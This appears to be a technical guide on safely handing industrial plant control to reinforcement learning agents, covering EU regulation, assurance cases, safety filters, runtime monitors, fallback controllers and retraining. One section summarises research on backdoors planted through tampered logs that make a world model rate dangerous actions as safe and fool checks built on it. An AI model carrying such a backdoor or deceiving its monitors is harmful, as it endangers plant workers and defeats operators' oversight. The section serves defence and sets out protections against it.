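The owner still has to show that the agent is no worse than the hazard analysis assumes. A control system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours places about 0.088 demands a year on the safety function. If that function fails on one demand in 100, an accident occurs about once in 1,140 years. If the agent gets more reward by running close to a limit and triggers the safety function once a year, the accident rate rises to once in 100 years, even though the safety function itself is unchanged. Above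 one demand a year, the standards treat the function as high-demand and require a different calculation.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing safety standards can be applied to it, additional methods can fill the gaps, or no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes levels of use. An agent that replaces an ordinary controller is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by triggering it more often. The report has a separate level for AI that is isolated from the safety function well enough to rule out such effects, and an owner should aim for that level.

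A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so an agent cannot comply with it as a safety valve complies with a standard. The standards bodies started a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard.

### European law in December 2026

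The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Whether they apply to an agent depends largely on whether it is a safety component. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and the dates when the requirements apply. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

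An agent that saves energy by adjusting set-points could fall on either side of this line. Its purpose is optimisation, but a bad set-point might overheat a vessel. The owner's best argument is that the independent safety function prevents the agent's failures from endangering anyone. The legal classification then depends on the same hazard analysis as the engineering case. The argument is weaker for an agent that moves actuators directly.

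Critical infrastructure, such as water, gas, heating and electricity supply, has its own high-risk category, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system falls into this category only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and its operator is a designated critical entity, so the same agent at an undesignated company would be outside it.

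The examples don't settle whether a plant controller is high-risk. A tool that forecasts electricity demand to optimise a grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. This suggests that a system is more likely to be high-risk if it acts without a human, as an agent controlling a water network would. But the distinction is hard to draw. McCann FitzGerald list detecting anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports monitoring of critical functions. The European Commission also describes a nearly identical tool as lacking a safety function because an operator checks its findings. The draft dates from May 2026, before the new definition came into force in July.

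The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, which includes warehouse vehicles and moulding machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for safety components in critical infrastructure |
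| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for safety components of other regulated products, such as pressure equipment, and matching requirements for machinery |

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, though it is open to interpretation whether a network frozen after training counts as self-evolving. According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, new machines must also list the software they need to run safely and collect evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. An owner who changes a machine's software in a way that creates a new hazard and requires changes to its safety system can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer.

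Trade unionists have criticised the wait until 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements still apply. A manufacturer therefore has to build a safe machine, but has few binding rules on how to show that its learned parts are safe.

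The standards offer little help so far. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to an update of that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It covers the supplier's quality management, so an assessor cannot test a policy against it.

Under the transition rules, a critical infrastructure agent in use before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Retraining on new logs could count as such a change, so an owner who installs an agent in 2027 and plans to update it should prepare for full compliance from the start.

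### A nuclear regulator's approach

Nuclear regulators scale their demands to the consequences of failure. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects two lines of argument for software in a safety system. The first, excellence in production, is that the developers followed demanding standards throughout. The second, independent confidence-building, is that people outside the development team analysed and tested the finished product.

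Neither development records nor independent testing can easily show that an agent trained offline is safe. A complete record of its training does not explain why its weights produce safe actions, and independent testers can test it only on models until it acts on the plant. In 2024 the British, Canadian and US regulators jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear applications, which take into account the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

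Montana, Jacobs and colleagues describe a case at the demanding end of this range in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*. Their agent takes over when a submarine reactor loses its coolant pump and must rely on the natural circulation of hot and cold water. They trained it in a simulator to produce as much power as possible without exceeding a temperature limit while the vessel tilts. They write that for such tasks it is critical to be able to rigorously verify the system's behaviour.

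The agent kept the temperature below the limit in normal tests, but not when its sensor readings were less accurate than in training. The researchers trained one version with errors of up to 1 K in its temperature readings, chosen to make the best action as unclear as possible. Larger errors still made it break the limit, although its performance degraded more slowly than that of a version trained without errors. A regulator would want to know how often the real sensors could be wrong by more than 1 K.

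### Where an accepted route exists

A learned controller is easiest to approve where the plant's safety does not depend on it.

| Agent's role | Route to approval in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recommends set-points to an operator | The plant's ordinary review of changes |
| Sends set-points within fixed limits | The same review, if the direct loops can handle every permitted value and the safety function is independent |
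| Moves actuators directly | The same review in principle, but the hazard analysis has to allow for every movement the actuators can make |
| Performs a safety function with fixed weights | Case-by-case assessment, with no accepted standard for judging the network |
| Performs a safety function and keeps learning | No accepted route under IEC 61508 |

Even in the second and third rows, the review requires an argument about an unfamiliar kind of controller, and most plants have no template for such an argument.

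### The assurance case, claim by claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The most widely known guidance for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

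AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. An agent has no list of correct actions, and its choices determine which states it encounters next. AMLAS-RL, a 2025 extension, adapts the stages to reinforcement learning and makes the process iterative, so that a hazard found during verification can lead to new requirements or a new reward. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. In the proposed replacement, the agent is trained in a world model that was itself learned, so the safety case has to cover both the agent and the world model.

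The top claim should be narrow. For the temperature plant, the claim could be that the agent keeps the deviation within 1 in the listed operating modes when the sensors work and disturbances are at most 0.2, and that it triggers the safety function no more often than the hazard analysis assumes. Five claims support this top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the logs reveal the effect of every action in every listed mode | Audit of who chose each action and why, measured excitation, records of test signals | A cause that nobody recorded, or a tampered record, can pass every test on the same logs |
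| Model: its error stays below a stated bound wherever the agent can take the plant | Tests on reserved operating modes, step tests, replayed faults | The agent will visit states that are missing from the logs |
| Policy: if the model's error stays below that bound, the agent keeps the plant within its limits | Formal proof, search for failures | The proof assumes the bound, and an unsuccessful search proves nothing |
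| Integration: the agent receives the same signals and timing as in training, and the safety function stays independent | Tests on the actual control hardware with added delays and sensor faults | A delay that the expert tolerated can make the agent unstable |
| Operation: the plant stays as the case describes it | Monitoring, control of changes, operator training | Equipment ages gradually, and no single day's change may trigger a review |

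The claim that the world model is accurate is usually the weakest part of the safety case. Engineers can repeat integration tests on real hardware and check a proof line by line, but data from the states the expert usually visits provide little evidence about the model's accuracy in the states the agent visits. Engineers should therefore record the source of the model's error bound for each region the agent can reach. If the only support for a region's bound is that several networks agree, the safety case should exclude that region.

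The operation claim depends on records. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A plant should store each input the agent received, each action it sent and the exact version of its weights. Retraining the agent means arguing the policy claim again, and retraining the world model means arguing both the policy claim and the model claim again.

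### Tampering with the logs or the model

Anyone who can alter the logs can alter what the world model learns, and therefore what the agent learns, without touching the agent itself. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks. It describes five phases of an attack that uses a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input activates. An attacker implants the backdoor in the training data, it survives training and testing, an ordinary-looking situation activates it, it distorts a prediction or an action, and the system may then store the outcome as legitimate experience.

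In a plant, such a model would predict normally until a certain combination of readings appeared, and then rate a dangerous action as safe. Held-out logs would rarely contain that combination, and an ensemble trained on the same altered records might not reveal the fault either. If engineers also used the model to check the agent's actions during operation, it would approve the dangerous one. Liu and colleagues call this a predictive safety illusion. Most of the attacks in the survey concern robots, vehicles and image or video models, so how easily they would work on a plant's historian is uncertain.

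The basic defences also protect against honest mistakes, such as someone rescaling a sensor without telling anyone. Engineers should copy the logs to storage that nobody can overwrite, record every later correction, and compare samples with an independent source such as laboratory results. They should digitally sign the dataset, the world model and the weights so that an assessor can confirm that the installed agent is the one in the assurance case. Step tests and energy balances also help because they compare the model with physics instead of the logs. The safety function should share neither the agent's sensors nor its network connection.

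### Searching for failures with a learned surrogate

Random tests of a good agent mostly repeat situations it handles well. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to choose more revealing tests. Each test starts from a configuration, such as the layout of a car park or the starting posture of a robot. In a plant, the configuration could combine starting temperatures, a sequence of feed changes and a stuck valve.

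The researchers trained the world model on step-by-step records of the agent's own training. It predicts what the agent will observe and do next, whether the run will end, and whether it will end in failure. For a new configuration c, it imagines K runs and calculates a score:

s(c) = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ pₖₜ fₖₜ

Here pₖₜ is the predicted probability that run k ends at step t, and fₖₜ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. If a run has a 20% chance of ending early, with f = 0.9, and an 80% chance of ending later, with f = 0.05, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. A search algorithm looks for configurations with high scores, and only those are run in the real simulator.

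The table shows the average number of new failures that the simulator confirmed in 50 runs. Each figure is for the best combination of an ensemble and a search algorithm.

| Task | DreamTest | Best competing surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The advantage on the humanoid task was not statistically significant. Random testing of the parking agent found an average of only 0.5 failures in 50 runs, so a guided search can expose weaknesses that a random test would probably miss. When the model imagined only one step of the driving task instead of the whole run, it ranked configurations about as well as chance.

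Xu and colleagues also found two ways to misjudge such a search. When they reran recorded driving tests with the final agent, 10% of the outcomes were different because the agent had changed since the recording. In another driving experiment, 33 of about 37 failures were exact repeats of known ones. An owner should therefore run every test on the exact agent to be installed and count only new failures.

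The scores rank configurations but are not probabilities, and the imagined runs drifted from the real ones. The method still works because a simulator confirms each failure. An owner who used a world model for lack of a simulator can't confirm failures this way. The best substitute is a separately built model, preferably one that includes known physics. If the agent fails in that model, either the agent is unsafe or the model is wrong, and engineers have to find out which before going further.

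Engineers cannot estimate a failure rate from a search that finds no failures, because the search selects tests deliberately instead of sampling normal operation. The failure-free hours discussed earlier have to come from the plant.

### Proving that the agent stays within its limits

Formal verification covers every situation in a mathematical description of the plant, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers look for an invariant set, a range of states that the plant cannot leave once inside, whatever the disturbance.

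An agent for the temperature plant with a gain of 1 sets u = −x, so the plant follows x′ = (a − b)x + w. If engineers have established that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, then a − b lies between 0.25 and 0.55. After a deviation of up to 0.45, the next is at most 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.4475, so x stays within 0.45 if it starts there. After a deviation at the limit of 1, the next is at most 0.75, so the agent also keeps x within the limit from every permitted start.

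If the logs are consistent with b as low as −0.5, the factor could be 1.45. Deviations could then grow by 45% at each step, so the argument gives no bound on them. The agent and the true plant are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the engineers know about the plant.

Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to work out how precisely they need to know the effect of heating before they plan a test signal. The limit of 1 holds as long as a − b lies between −0.8 and 0.8. With the same range for a, b has to lie between 0.15 and 1.65. The signal in the earlier audit example, which narrowed b to between 0.39 and 0.61, would be more than enough.

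A neural controller consists of weighted sums and simple functions rather than a single gain, so software can calculate, for any range of inputs, a range that is certain to contain the outputs. Combining this range with the plant model gives the possible next states. For a network that computes u = −x, inputs between 0.5 and 1 give actions between −1 and −0.5. The highest possible next deviation is 0.95 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.95. For inputs between 0 and 0.5, it is 0.675. The negative half is symmetrical, so checking four ranges proves that the limit of 1 holds.

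This simple method overestimates the danger because it pairs the highest temperature in each range with the weakest cooling in that range, which the agent would never apply at that temperature. Proving the tighter bound of 0.45 takes 144 equal ranges instead of four. With ten state variables, four ranges per variable make about a million combinations, while 144 make about 4 × 10²¹. Better tools track how the action depends on temperature and need far fewer ranges, but large networks and plants with many variables remain difficult. Engineers should first try to prove that the plant stays within its hard limits, rather than prove the tightest possible bound. If that is too hard, a safety filter can check each action during operation, but it depends on the same knowledge of the plant.

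The proof also has to allow for what the model leaves out. If the real next deviation can fall outside the model's range by up to e, the largest possible next deviation when the plant starts at the limit is 0.75 + e, so the plant is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if e is at most 0.25. The largest error in a held-out test does not establish that bound, and neither does a 95% uncertainty range, because one outcome in 20 falls outside the range even if it is accurate.

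A bound that always holds has to come partly from physics. In the temperature plant, the heater's rated power limits how large b can be, and the heat losses limit a. A short step test on the real plant, with the expert controller in charge before and after, can confirm that heating raises the temperature and give a lower bound on the increase.

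## Protecting the plant and handing over control

An assurance case can be wrong about the plant, so engineers also need protections that work while the agent is running.

| Protection | When it acts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Before an action reaches the plant | It misjudges the action's effect |
| Monitor | After readings depart from the world model's predictions | It reacts too late, or to harmless changes |
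| Fallback to the expert controller | When the filter, the monitor or an operator calls for it | The expert can no longer recover the plant |
| Independent safety function | When the plant comes close to a dangerous state | It shares a sensor or valve with the controller |

The safety function often shuts the plant down, which is safe but expensive. The other three protections should make that rare.

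### Checking each action before sending it

A safety filter checks each of the agent's actions and replaces any that could break a limit. In the temperature plant, the next deviation is 0.9x + 0.5u, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.2. Suppose the current deviation is x = 0.8 and the agent proposes u = +0.4. The deviation could then reach 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.12, which is above the limit, so the filter rejects the action. The expert's action, u = −0.32, leads to at most 0.72 − 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.76, so the filter can send that instead.

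Another option is to change the agent's action as little as possible. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, derived a short formula for this, which holds when only one limit is at stake:

u_safe = u − λg, with λ = max(0, (p − C)/g²)

Here p is the predicted value of the limited quantity, C is its limit, and g is the effect of the action on it. In the example, p = 0.92, C = 0.8 (which leaves room for the disturbance) and g = 0.5. This gives λ = 0.48 and u_safe = 0.16, so the deviation could reach 1.00, compared with 0.76 under the expert's action. The smaller correction preserves more of the agent's plan, but it lets the plant run up to its limit, where the safety function may trip.

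Dalal and colleagues tested their filter on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a boundary. No agent violated a limit in ten training runs per task. When the researchers penalised violations in the reward instead of using the filter, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation.

The filter's model was fitted to random actions. When a single random action was held throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately, but the filter protected less well. An expert's logs vary even less, so a low prediction error on them is poor evidence that a filter will protect the plant.

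### Looking more than one step ahead

A plant can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. Suppose heating takes one extra step to act. If x = 0.8 and the previous action was +0.4, the next deviation may reach 1.12 whatever the controller does now, so the filter should have refused the previous action. It must keep the plant inside an invariant set, from which some permitted action always prevents a violation.

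Schoellig and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- **Reachability analysis** calculates the largest such set in advance, on a grid of states. The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables.
- **A control barrier function** b(x) measures the remaining margin and limits how fast it may shrink. For the temperature plant, b could be 1 − |x|, with a rule that each step may use up at most half the margin. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.2, so the next deviation may be at most 0.9, and the action at most −0.04.
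- **A predictive safety filter** searches for a complete backup plan. The plan starts as close as possible to the agent's action and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe.
- **Model predictive shielding** simulates a fixed backup controller from the state that the agent's action would produce. If the backup could not keep the limits from there, it takes over immediately.

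Shielding suits a plant that already has an expert controller, because the logs record how the plant behaves under the expert. Engineers need new knowledge only for the first simulated step, when the agent acts.

A predictive filter also needs a rule for what to do when it can't find a safe plan. The method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) keeps following the last valid plan, then switches to a simple controller when that plan ends. For linear plants, the design in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) guarantees that a new plan exists at every step if one existed at the start. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) presents a method that steers the plant back within its limits after an unexpected disturbance has pushed it outside them.

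### What the filter has to know

A filter that uses the agent's own world model can repeat the model's mistakes. The (0.5, −0.5) model wrongly predicts that heating cools the plant. At x = 0.8, it predicts a deviation of at most 0.4 for the action u = +0.4, so the filter approves it. The filter rejects the best action, u = −1.44, because the model predicts a deviation between 0.92 and 1.32.

The filter's estimate of how actions affect the plant should therefore come from another source, such as a step test, the heater's rated power or a heat balance. The estimate does not have to be exact. If engineers know only that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest action the filter can allow at x = 0.8 falls from 0.16 to 0.067. The filter still allows the expert's action, even at x = 1, where it leads to at most 0.99.

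Separate sensors matter as much as a separate model. If the agent and the filter share a thermometer that reads 0.5 too low, a true deviation of 0.8 reads as 0.3. The filter then calculates that u = +0.4 leads to a deviation of at most 0.67 and allows it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

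### Correcting actions in a simulated polymer reactor

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), at Imperial College London and Shell, tried to learn a correction from logs alone. Their paper, *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, uses a simulated polymerisation reactor in which the reaction can run away above about 365 K. For each of three tasks, they recorded 100 runs under PI controllers with randomly drawn gains.

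They used the records to train two kinds of agent, one by behaviour cloning and one by implicit Q-learning (IQL). They also trained a network ĉ(s, a) to predict the cost of an action, defined as the sum of the errors in polymer concentration and temperature. Before each action reaches the reactor, the correction moves it a short way in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

a ← a − η∇ₐĉ(s, a)

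The step size η controls how far each step moves the action. The researchers made the network convex in the action, so the predicted cost is bowl-shaped and has no false minima.

The table shows average scores, on a scale where the worst recorded run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

| Controller | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded PI controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
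| Cloned agent | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Cloned agent with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL agent | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL agent with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak cloned agent but hardly changed the stronger IQL agent's average score. It mainly helped the IQL agent in bad runs. During start-up, that agent's lowest score rose from 72.7 to 81.1, although its average fell slightly. The corrected cloned agent overshot its targets early in the run. Durkin and colleagues had to tune η in the simulator because too large a step could cause larger overshoots and instability.

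An ordinary network without the convex shape predicted the cost more accurately than the convex network, with an average error of 0.47 instead of 2.20, but its corrections controlled the reactor less well. The two networks often recommended changing the coolant temperature in opposite directions. As in the temperature plant, fitting the records well did not guarantee that a network would move the actuator in the right direction.

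The correction that Durkin and colleagues call a safety layer lowers the expected error, but it doesn't check actions against any limit or block those that could start a runaway reaction. A plant that used it would still need a filter to do that.

### Stopping when predictions go wrong

A monitor compares the world model's predictions with what the plant actually does. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, proposed to use the prediction error as a signal to stop the agent. At each step, their world model predicts the next 16 readings. Once those readings have arrived, the monitor calculates the average error:

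e = (1/16) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

The error rose clearly when the researchers increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure and when they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. They tested only detection, not the proposed emergency stop, and reported no false-alarm rate.

The threshold is hard to choose. In one of their tests, tripling the gear ratio in a simulated robot arm's elbow raised the error from about 0.4 to 1.0, but the error had already peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. Any threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the healthy arm. Start-ups and product changes could cause the same problem in a plant, so engineers should set a separate threshold for each operating mode.

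Some changes were lost in the noise of the average error but were visible in individual readings. However, watching every sensor separately causes many false alarms. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the alarm sounds beyond three standard deviations, a sensor read every half hour causes about 47 false alarms a year. Fifty independent sensors cause about 2,400, or more than six a day. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations cuts the total to about 55 a year, but small faults then go unnoticed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

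A better approach is to accumulate evidence over time. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode, however long the monitor has been running. With week-long episodes and a limit of 1%, a plant would have at most about one false alarm every two years on average. This guarantee does not cover missed faults.

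With half-hour readings, an average over 16 steps takes eight hours to complete, so a slow plant also needs a check on each single step. Even that check can come too late. If the agent whose model has heating cool the plant takes over at x = 0.5, it sets u = +0.5 and its model predicts a deviation of 0, but the actual deviation is between 0.5 and 0.9. The monitor detects the error at once, and the expert can still recover. If the agent takes over at x = 0.8 instead, it sets u = +0.8, and the deviation can reach 1.32 before the monitor has a reading to compare with the prediction, so only a filter could prevent this.

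A large prediction error does not show what caused it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists model mismatch, changed conditions, sensor faults and attacks as possible causes, and adds that small errors do not prove safety.

### Falling back on a trusted controller

The fallback has to take over while it can still recover the plant. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) builds this requirement into a system for robots. The system has a learning agent, a "teacher" that uses a physical model and whose only goal is safety, and a trigger that switches between them.

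The trigger acts at the edge of a smaller inner region, before the robot reaches a safety limit. This leaves a buffer for delays in computing, communication and the actuators. The teacher then updates its physical model from the latest readings, calculates a control rule that leads the robot back to the inner region, and returns control to the agent.

In a simulated course with uneven ground and ice, a robot using this system finished in 45.3 seconds. With the teacher alone, it took 55.5 seconds and used more energy. With two older designs that also had backup controllers, one robot fell and the other hit an obstacle. Mao and colleagues argue that such designs assume the backup is reliable, which is doubtful when the backup's physical model no longer fits the surroundings. A real four-legged robot using their system also withstood kicks, side pushes and a load of about four pounds dropped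 on its back.

The teacher's guarantee holds only if the error in its physical model stays within a bound. An added mechanism estimates this error during operation and tries to compensate when it grows too large. The agent in that study also learns on the live machine, which the replacement proposal rules out, but the same trigger and backup could protect an agent with fixed weights.

In the temperature plant, the expert can recover from any deviation up to 1, because the next deviation is at most 0.9. The buffer can therefore be small, provided that a filter limits each action. Without a filter, a trigger that monitors only the temperature is much weaker, because one bad action could take the plant from a deviation of 0.34 past its limit if the heater allows actions up to +1.

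### Switching without a jolt

A fallback can cause an accident if it starts from the wrong internal state. Suppose the expert is a PI controller that sets u = −0.4x − 0.1I, where x is the deviation from target and I is its running sum. The agent has held the temperature 0.1 above target for 100 steps, and the idle expert has kept summing the deviations, so I = 10. When the expert takes over, it sets u = −1.04, whereas the agent was using +0.02. The deviation drops to −0.43 at the next step and falls below the limit of −1 at the fourth, even without any disturbance.

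Bumpless transfer prevents this by matching the new controller's output to the old one's at the moment of the switch. Here, the control system has to set

I = −(u + 0.4x)/0.1 = −(0.02 + 0.04)/0.1 = −0.6.

The expert then also starts at +0.02 and moves gradually towards its own settings. The system should keep updating I in this way while the agent is in control, so the expert is always ready to take over.

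If the agent has just sent a dangerous action, the switch should start the expert from an internal state that engineers have tested for emergencies, even if this makes the actuators jump. Matching the expert's output to the agent's action would avoid the jump but prolong the danger.

Before it takes control, an agent with memory should spend some time receiving live readings and the actions the plant actually carried out. An agent that outputs changes to a setting, as those of Durkin and colleagues do, also needs the setting's current value, or it may apply its first change to an outdated one.

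### The order of the handover

Each stage of the handover should give the agent a little more influence, and should begin only if evidence from the previous stage supports it. Before the first stage begins, engineers should write down the conditions for moving forward or back a stage.

| Stage | Start when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and timing tests | The plant's review of the change is complete, and the fallback works with the agent disconnected | A signal, unit or delay differs from training |
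| Shadow operation | All signals and delays match, and the agent always answers in time | The filter would refuse more actions than in offline tests, or the monitor raises alarms in normal operation |
| Advice to operators | The agent has run in every mode where it will act, and engineers have examined its largest disagreements with the expert | Operators reject advice because of information the agent lacks, or followed advice has unexpected effects |
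| Narrow authority | A calculation shows that no permitted action can break a limit | A limit is broken, the safety function acts more often, or the agent does worse than the expert |
| Wider authority | Measured action effects match the model, and the agent has beaten the expert in a fair comparison | Any condition for leaving narrow authority occurs, or the plant changes |

The interface tests use the real control hardware, with recorded readings as input. Engineers should also delay messages, freeze sensors and cut the network connection to confirm that the expert controller takes over. The world model's prediction errors can also reveal interface faults. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their agent from a simulator to a quadcopter, these errors quickly exposed flipped coordinates, mismatched outputs and late sensor readings.

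In shadow operation, engineers can measure how often the agent misses its deadline, how often the filter would refuse its actions, and how far those actions differ from the expert's. They cannot see what the agent's actions would have done, because the expert keeps control. For example, at x = 0.5 the expert sets u = −0.2, and the next deviation is between 0.15 and 0.55. The best agent would have set −0.9 and the dangerous one +0.5, but the next reading is the same with either agent. A longer shadow period doesn't help, because the expert always brings the plant back to familiar states and the consequences of the agent's choices never build up.

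"Shadow mode" can also mean a riskier arrangement, as in Gassert and Althoff's *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024), where the agent learns while sharing control with an existing controller. In one version, the system carries out whichever action the agent's value function rates higher. On a simple navigation task, the agent and controller together did better than the controller alone, though the controller still chose more than 90% of the actions when they shared control. On a plant, this method would give the agent control wherever it overestimates its own actions. An owner who is offered a shadow mode should ask whether any of the agent's actions reach the plant.

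In the advice stage, operators decide whether to follow the agent's advice. This works for set-points that change every hour, but not for valves that move every second. Operators may follow the advice mainly when conditions are already good, so good results after they follow it don't necessarily show that it helped. They should record their reason each time they decline it. If the reason is often a noise they heard or a laboratory result, the agent is missing an input.

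### How much authority is enough?

Narrow authority means that the agent can adjust the expert's action only within a small band. In the temperature plant, let the agent add a correction δ of at most d in size, so that u = −0.4x + δ. The next deviation is then

x′ = 0.7x + bδ + w,

where b is the effect of heating. The logs establish the 0.7. The limit of 1 holds for every possible choice by the agent if 0.7 + |b|d + 0.2 ≤ 1, which means d ≤ 0.1/|b|.

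As with the test signal described earlier, engineers need only an upper bound on the size of b, not its sign. If they know that |b| is at most 1, they can allow corrections of up to 0.1. The deviation would then stay within 0.83 even with the agent that heats a hot plant. That agent would perform badly, but engineers could discover this without an accident.

Within such a band, the best agent lowers the mean squared deviation by about 39% with corrections of up to 0.1, and by 48% with corrections of up to 0.2, which are safe if b is 0.5. Full authority would give 49%. Other plants may require much larger departures from the expert, but an owner should calculate the gain at each band width before giving the agent more control.

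This stage also provides the first fair comparison of the agent and the expert. Engineers can randomly assign blocks of time to each controller so that changes in the weather or the feed don't systematically bias the result. They should ignore the start of each block, when the plant still reflects the previous controller's actions. Under the expert, only 3% of a deviation remains after ten steps. The blocks also help engineers measure the effect of heating, because the two controllers respond differently to the same temperature.

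### Drift and maintenance

A good result at handover may not last, because even a repair can make the plant more dangerous under the agent's control. Suppose technicians replace the heater in the temperature plant with one that has twice the effect, so b rises from 0.5 to 1. Under the expert, x now shrinks to 0.5x instead of 0.7x, so control improves. Under the best agent, u = −1.8x, the plant follows x′ = −0.9x + w. It overshoots at every step, and an unlucky sequence of disturbances can push the deviation close to 2.

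The old filter doesn't prevent this if it still assumes b is at most 0.6. At x = 1, it would calculate that the agent's action takes the deviation no lower than −0.43, when the real figure is −1.1. After any work on sensors, actuators or process equipment, the expert should therefore run the plant until engineers have repeated the step test and updated the filter. The agent can then return with narrow authority.

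To catch slow changes, engineers should plot monthly values of the monitor's average error, the number of refused actions and the agent's lead over the expert controller. A steady trend is a reason to reduce the agent's authority even if no alarm has sounded.

### Retraining on the agent's own data

Once the agent runs the plant, the new logs contain its actions instead of the expert's. If the agent always sets u = −1.8x, those logs show only that a − 1.8b = 0. Like the old logs, they are not enough on their own to determine a and b separately. Together, the two sets of logs give a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but only if the plant did not change between them.

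Suppose the plant has started to lose heat faster, and a has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. The new logs then give a − 1.8b = −0.1. Combining this equation with the old one, a − 0.4b = 0.7, gives b = 0.57 and a = 0.93. The retrained model would show the plant holding heat better than before, although it now holds heat worse. Returning control to the expert for regular blocks of time, or adding small test signals, prevents this error by providing varied data from the same period.

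The logs also have to record the agent's proposed action separately from the action the plant carried out. *Towards Safe World Models* describes how a filter's interventions can corrupt training data. In the earlier example, the agent proposed +0.4 at x = 0.8, but the filter sent −0.32, and the deviation fell to 0.56 on average. If the historian stores +0.4 next to 0.56, the record implies that b = −0.4. The next model, if trained on enough such records, would predict that heating cools the plant.

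*Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of normal and difficult cases, then releasing it in shadow mode or on a small scale, with the old version ready to restore. The survey found little direct evidence on how to renew a safety argument automatically after repeated updates. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that any change to the agent, the monitor or the backup requires checking detection errors, delays and the chance of recovery together. A retrained agent should therefore start again in shadow mode, however well the previous one performed.

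### Keeping the expert, and the people who know it

An expert controller kept as a fallback slowly becomes unreliable if nobody uses it. Engineers stop tuning it, someone modifies a valve without testing the controller on it, and the people who wrote its rules leave. Operators also lose practice if the agent handles every ordinary disturbance. They then take over only in unusual situations, with little recent experience of how the plant responds.

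A practical remedy is to let the expert controller run the plant on a regular schedule, such as one day a month, and to have operators practise the switch. This tests the fallback, keeps the operators' skills fresh, provides a new baseline for the agent, and adds variety to the logs, but control is slightly worse on those days.

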